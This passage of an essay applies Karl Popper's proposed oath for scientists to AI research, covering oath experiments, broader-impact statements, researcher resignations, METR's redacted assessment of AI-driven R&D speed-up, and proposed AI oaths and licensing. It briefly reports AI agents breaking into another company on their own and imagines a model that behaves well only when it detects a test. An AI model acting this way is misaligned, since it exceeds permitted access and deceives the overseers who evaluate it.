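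These results are discouraging, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. In a case about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of professionals with the code and 59% without it chose the same option, and even that gap was not significant. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested what the code adds to a general appeal to ethics. Participants did not swear an oath, and they reported what they would do, which may differ from how they would act. McNamara and colleagues also cite several earlier experiments, mostly in business, in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and a couple that found no effect.

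A side result is more interesting for Popper. Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were significantly more willing to write the software. The study did not randomly assign who knew about the scandal, so the difference may arise because more conscientious students follow the news. Still, the result fits Popper's complaint that moral discussion gets too abstract, and a teacher could easily use such cases. But recognising the problem was not enough at Volkswagen, where the engineers objected to managers but never went to the authorities.

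Oaths do better than codes in a much larger experiment, though on an easier question. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths on about 21,500 people in the United States and Britain, and published the results in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) explains that participants earned money by sorting numbers and then paid tax on whatever income they chose to report. They could therefore keep more money by lying. Overall, they reported 86% of what they had earned.

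Adding an oath raised that share by 3.9 percentage points on average. The most effective oath, which specifically mentioned honestly reporting income from the task, raised it by 8.5 points. That is a large gain when most people are already fairly honest. The researchers, quoted by the British Psychological Society, called such oaths "low-key, cost-effective interventions".

Oaths that appealed to people's morality or social responsibility had surprisingly little effect. This is bad news for Popper, because the overriding loyalty to humanity in his oath is about as general as such appeals get. IESE Business School suggests that these appeals may have failed because the task was private, and might work better in public declarations. If so, a ceremony in front of teachers and classmates could have more effect than a sentence on a screen, but the experiment did not test that.

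Popper's students would also take the oath years before they had to act on it. Participants in the tax game were somewhat more honest if they saw the oath just before reporting their income than if they saw it before the sorting task, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nobody can extrapolate from a delay of minutes to one of thirty years. Participants also knew what they had earned, so the right answer was obvious. A chemist who suspects that a compound might become a weapon has to work out whether that is true and what to do about it, and might lose a job for acting.

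A better test would follow students for years. Some classes could draft their own oath, as Popper wanted, while others studied a standard code or took the usual ethics course. Researchers could then compare how often the graduates raised concerns about their projects and whether those concerns were well founded, since counting concerns alone would reward false alarms.

Until someone runs that test, students drafting an oath would do well to add a few specific promises to the general ones. For example, they might promise to write down the worst plausible use of a result before publishing it and to show the note to a colleague outside the laboratory. Both the student and the colleague could then tell whether the promise had been kept.

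## What the oath would ask of AI researchers

The few writers who have connected Popper's address with AI do little more than mention it. Siafakas, in *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?* (2021), gives Popper part of one sentence and says that all such proposals rest on the principle "first, do no harm". That principle summarizes Popper's proposal poorly, because he put the growth of knowledge first and wanted scientists to search for dangers. Ferrari, in *An "ethical pledge" would commit scientists to think more deeply* (2019), reports the mathematician Hannah Fry's call for an oath and names Popper only as a forerunner. What Popper's oath implies about AI must therefore be inferred, and people who accept the oath could reasonably infer different things.

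### Foresight before publication

AI researchers have already tried something close to the duty of foresight. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring authors to write about the broader impact of their work, including its ethical aspects and possible effects on society. Authors who thought this did not apply to them could say so. Popper's oath has no such exemption, since it covers every kind of study.

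Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read a sample of the statements for their 2021 study, *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Researchers had written about topics including bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and some suggested ways to reduce the harm. The statements varied in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the full set of statements and concluded in 2022 that such a requirement needs the right incentives, clear guidance and open discussion of the results. Both studies looked at what researchers wrote, so they don't show whether anyone foresaw a harm correctly or changed a project because of it.

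NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. In the 2025 version, authors say whether their paper discusses both good and bad effects on society, and briefly explain their answer. Another question covers safeguards for releasing data or models that carry a high risk of misuse. Answering "no" is not in itself grounds for rejection. The safeguards question improves on a general essay because readers can check whether the safeguards exist. But authors usually fill in the checklist after finishing the research, and Popper wanted students to think about dangers constantly.

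Suppose a doctoral student finds a cheaper way to train a model to spot flaws in software. The student can't predict what AI will look like in five years, but can run the model on old programs whose flaws are public and count how many it finds that an intruder could use. The result would support a conditional prediction about what an intruder could do with the model, much as a chemist can predict what a pesticide would do to fish if it reached them. If the student wrote on a risk form only that the method might help criminals, readers would learn almost nothing.

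Ignorance may not be the main obstacle, though. Yoshua Bengio's work on deep learning helped make modern AI possible. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an October open letter to other researchers, Bengio (2026) says that AI researchers predicted, years or even decades in advance, most of the harms now appearing. He admits that he played down colleagues' warnings for a long time because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning, and says it ended only when ChatGPT came out. His account somewhat supports Popper's plan to start with beginners, who do not yet have a life's work to defend.

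The timing of a danger is harder to foresee than the danger itself, so people who are right about a danger may still leave themselves too little time to guard against it. For *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*, Gosier (2026) interviewed Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University. In a 2025 article, Sharma had described "rogue AI" as something that might emerge in the long term. The next summer, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, on their own. "Honestly, I did not really expect it to be this soon," Sharma said.

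### Leaving or staying

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over concerns that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Anthropic and its rival OpenAI develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote in a post quoted in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), seems to have agreed about the danger. He replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

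Popper ranked scientists' duty to humanity above their duties to teachers and colleagues. His oath did not mention employers, but it would be odd if a company had a stronger claim than a teacher who had freely shared knowledge. So Coxon had no duty to keep quiet for Anthropic's sake. But he didn't necessarily have a duty to resign, because Popper wanted scientists to warn people about dangers and work on countermeasures, and an insider may be better placed to do both.

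Bengio concedes this in his letter. He says there are real reasons to stay at a frontier company, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public, and he does not judge those who stay. He still wants people who put safety first to leave. He thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He also quotes Coxon, who told *Time* magazine that former colleagues had accepted the race as a fact and decided to keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible. Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI, and tells readers that it needs people like them. He therefore has an interest in whether they leave, but he can also offer them other work.

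Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, argued for having safety-minded people inside AI companies in a 2025 essay, *Ten people on the inside*. He imagined a company in a hurry where about ten employees worry about losing control of AI and most of the others do not worry much. With little computing power and limited goodwill from colleagues, those ten could still add safeguards that require little from the company and look for evidence of danger. If they all left, the company would presumably build much the same model without them.

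Both arguments depend on predictions that are hard to test, because nobody can observe the same company with and without its safety staff. Shlegeris's argument seems stronger for someone who can install a safeguard than for someone whose main work makes models more capable. There is also a risk that a researcher will find reasons to stay whatever the company does. The researcher could guard against this by writing down in advance what would count as failure, such as the company releasing a model over the safety team's written objection, and giving the note to a friend who works elsewhere. Popper did not suggest this, but it fits his demand that people look for their own mistakes.

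Employees in California who want to warn someone without resigning have some legal protection under SB 53, a 2025 state law. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

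SB 53 is much narrower than Popper's oath. Its protections are for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, while Popper's duty of foresight falls on anyone who produces the knowledge. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming might have to rely on more general laws. SB 53 covers reports to officials and managers, so it would not obviously protect an employee who took a warning straight to the public, as Coxon did after resigning.

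### Evidence that could help a rival

The first duty in Popper's oath is to further knowledge, which at a frontier AI company can conflict with preventing harm. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR saw training metrics, test scores for unreleased models and internal forecasts, and interviewed staff, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that the models' capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

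Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Scientists normally further knowledge by publishing, so that others can use their results and find their mistakes. But if faster AI development puts people in danger, publishing a way to speed it up may do harm. On the most plausible reading of Popper's ranking, loyalty to humanity overrides the duty to further knowledge when they conflict, so a researcher could withhold the method without breaking the oath.

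But the researcher would have to be withholding it for that reason, because a company that cared only about its lead would redact the same pages. Anyone who thinks it dangerous for rivals to speed up also has to explain why it is safer for their own company to do so. There may be a good explanation, for instance that the company is more careful than the others. But Bengio points out that each American company believes it must get there first and claims that only it would use the technology morally, which cannot be true of all of them.

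Withholding evidence also has a drawback. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) illustrates it by comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report from that August. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate only just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Someone who read only the public version could not have known how close the company was to the threshold of two.

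The difference matters because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed low catastrophic risks, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. Outside critics could have been honestly mistaken. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at publicly released models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump.

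METR could at least say whether the redactions affected its conclusions, which is much better than having no outside reader. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. More critics would be most useful in such cases, especially the people with different ideas whom Popper thought scientists need. Anthropic could show the material in confidence to several groups who disagree about AI, without giving it to competitors. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would not require Anthropic's consent.

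### Oaths for people who build AI

Microsoft executives Brad Smith and Harry Shum wrote in a 2018 foreword to the company's book *The Future Computed* that a Hippocratic Oath for coders could make sense. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, soon drafted one by adapting a modern version of the doctors' oath. Two years later he discussed the idea at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, according to a SETI Institute listing.

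Siafakas, a professor of medicine in Crete, wrote a longer oath in 2021. Those who take it promise to weigh the consequences for humankind before acting, which is close to the duty of foresight. They also promise to share their knowledge with colleagues to make AI safe. Redactions like Anthropic's could conflict with this promise if the withheld evidence would help others with safety. In other respects the oath is much stricter than Popper's. It rules out using AI to develop lethal weapons, while Popper would not blame scientists for defending a threatened country. It also includes a promise to prevent corrupt practices "even if my life is in danger".

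Dana Suskind, a surgeon in Chicago, proposed a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, in Suskind (2025), *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*. Engineers who take it promise to ask before deployment who benefits, who bears the risks, and what the long-term consequences might be. They also promise not to create tools that nobody can oversee, control or reverse. This is specific enough to change what someone does. Bengio says researchers still don't know how to control increasingly capable systems. If he is right, an engineer who took the second promise literally might have to stop working on frontier models.

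The most organised attempt at an oath for AI researchers is in Oxford, where people in the AI industry had approached the university's theologians for ethical guidance. The Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI) held a workshop on an oath in September 2025, which its *Looking Ahead* (2025) calls a beginning. Signatories could swear the oath either in the presence of God or in the light of truth and their conscience. They promise, in the draft in OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, to approach their work with humility and to make it governable. The promise of humility fits Popper's fallibilism well, but the draft contains no promise to look for misuse.

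A companion letter covers conflicts between conscience and the demands of the profession. Signatories say they will "exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience", and acknowledge that some people are much freer to speak out than others. This is easier on a junior employee than Popper's overriding loyalty, but it gives less help to someone who wants grounds to refuse an order. One copy of OCTAI's *Oxford Open Letter on AI* lists 97 confirmed signatories. The oath is progressing more slowly. Drake (2026), in *Why does the world need an AI Oath?*, says the group wants some months to reflect before it forms a fellowship of people who have taken the oath, because an oath should last a very long time.

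### How far the comparison with medicine holds

All these proposals borrow from medicine. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that AI development lacks much of what makes medical ethics work. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have duties to each patient. AI developers mostly work for companies whose interests may differ from those of the people their systems affect. AI development also lacks medicine's long professional history and its methods for turning principles into practice. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose their licence, while AI developers face no comparable penalty.

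Popper's oath avoids one of these objections. Although he compared humanity with the physician's patients, a scientist under his oath does not need a client, because the overriding loyalty is owed to humanity. An engineer who faithfully served a customer by building a system to manipulate voters would break the oath.

But patients also help shape medical ethics, because they can say where it hurts, refuse treatment and sue. Humanity can't do any of this, so researchers who swear loyalty to it also decide what that loyalty requires. Two researchers could swear the same oath, and then one could join a frontier company to keep AI out of worse hands while the other resigns to slow its development. Mittelstadt's point about shared aims therefore still counts against Popper.

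AI's short history as a profession is a less serious problem, because many of its researchers trained in universities and belong to the older scientific tradition that Popper had in mind in the second part of his oath. Bengio addresses his letter to the researchers he trained and those who trained on his work, much as one of Popper's teachers might have. His students can be loyal to him and still tell him he is wrong about leaving.

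Mittelstadt's objection about accountability is the hardest to answer, because Popper wanted a voluntary oath and had no penalties in mind. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, would add penalties by making AI engineering a licensed profession. Engineers would train to a common standard, follow compulsory technical and ethical rules, and risk losing their livelihood if they fell below a minimum standard of care. She told Gosier that engineers could then object to an order as contrary to professional standards without having to resign.

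Sharma opens with an example that also suits Popper's oath. In 2020 developers produced hundreds of AI tools to help with COVID-19, some in under a month. One review she cites tested 62 tools for diagnosis or prognosis and found none fit for clinical use. The problems came from bad data and weak methods, which developers could have avoided without much foresight. Popper's first duty, to set high standards and keep looking for errors, would have covered most of them.

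Licensing works best where a profession already agrees on good practice. Sharma reports that Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, doubts that AI engineers should face a professional standard of care, because their field is new and has no consensus. She replies that this is why the field needs a profession, which would force it to mature. Her argument is plausible for medical tools, where other people already know how to run a trial. It is less convincing for the danger that worried Coxon, because a licensing board cannot test engineers on how to control a system if nobody yet knows how.

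Licences, courts and patients probably influence doctors' conduct more than the Hippocratic Oath does. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that most medical schools no longer require graduates to recite the oath, although its principles still guide doctors.

### Many people, several companies

A doctor usually knows which patient a mistake has harmed, but thousands of people may work on one AI model, and nearly all of them can truthfully say it would exist without them. Drake says most people in AI have limited agency but still face moral decisions in their daily work. Popper's reasoning about nuclear war implies that most of the responsibility for an AI model lies with the few people who can decide whether to train and release it.

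But Popper also tied responsibility to special knowledge, and in a large company the people who know about a problem may have little power to fix it. Suppose a junior engineer notices that a model behaves well only when it detects a test. The engineer cannot cancel the release, but may be the only person who knows. Under Popper's oath, the engineer would have to report the problem and find out whether anyone acted. The executives would have to make sure such reports reached them, since they could hardly claim to be trying to foresee harm if they had made it risky to bring them bad news.

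Competition limits what even the executives can do alone. Szilard faced the same problem, though with less money involved. Bengio told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Investors add to the pressure. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public that November. Sharma told Gosier that the United States will not slow down unless rival countries agree to slow down too, and no American licensing board could arrange that.

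Bengio rejects the race as an excuse, and says that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave speeches to the Security Council very similar to his own. An engineer who wants to keep Popper's oath could ask the company to state publicly what it would need from its competitors before it slowed down, and whether it has offered them those terms. It would be hard to call the request disloyal if the company's chief executive has called for a slowdown.
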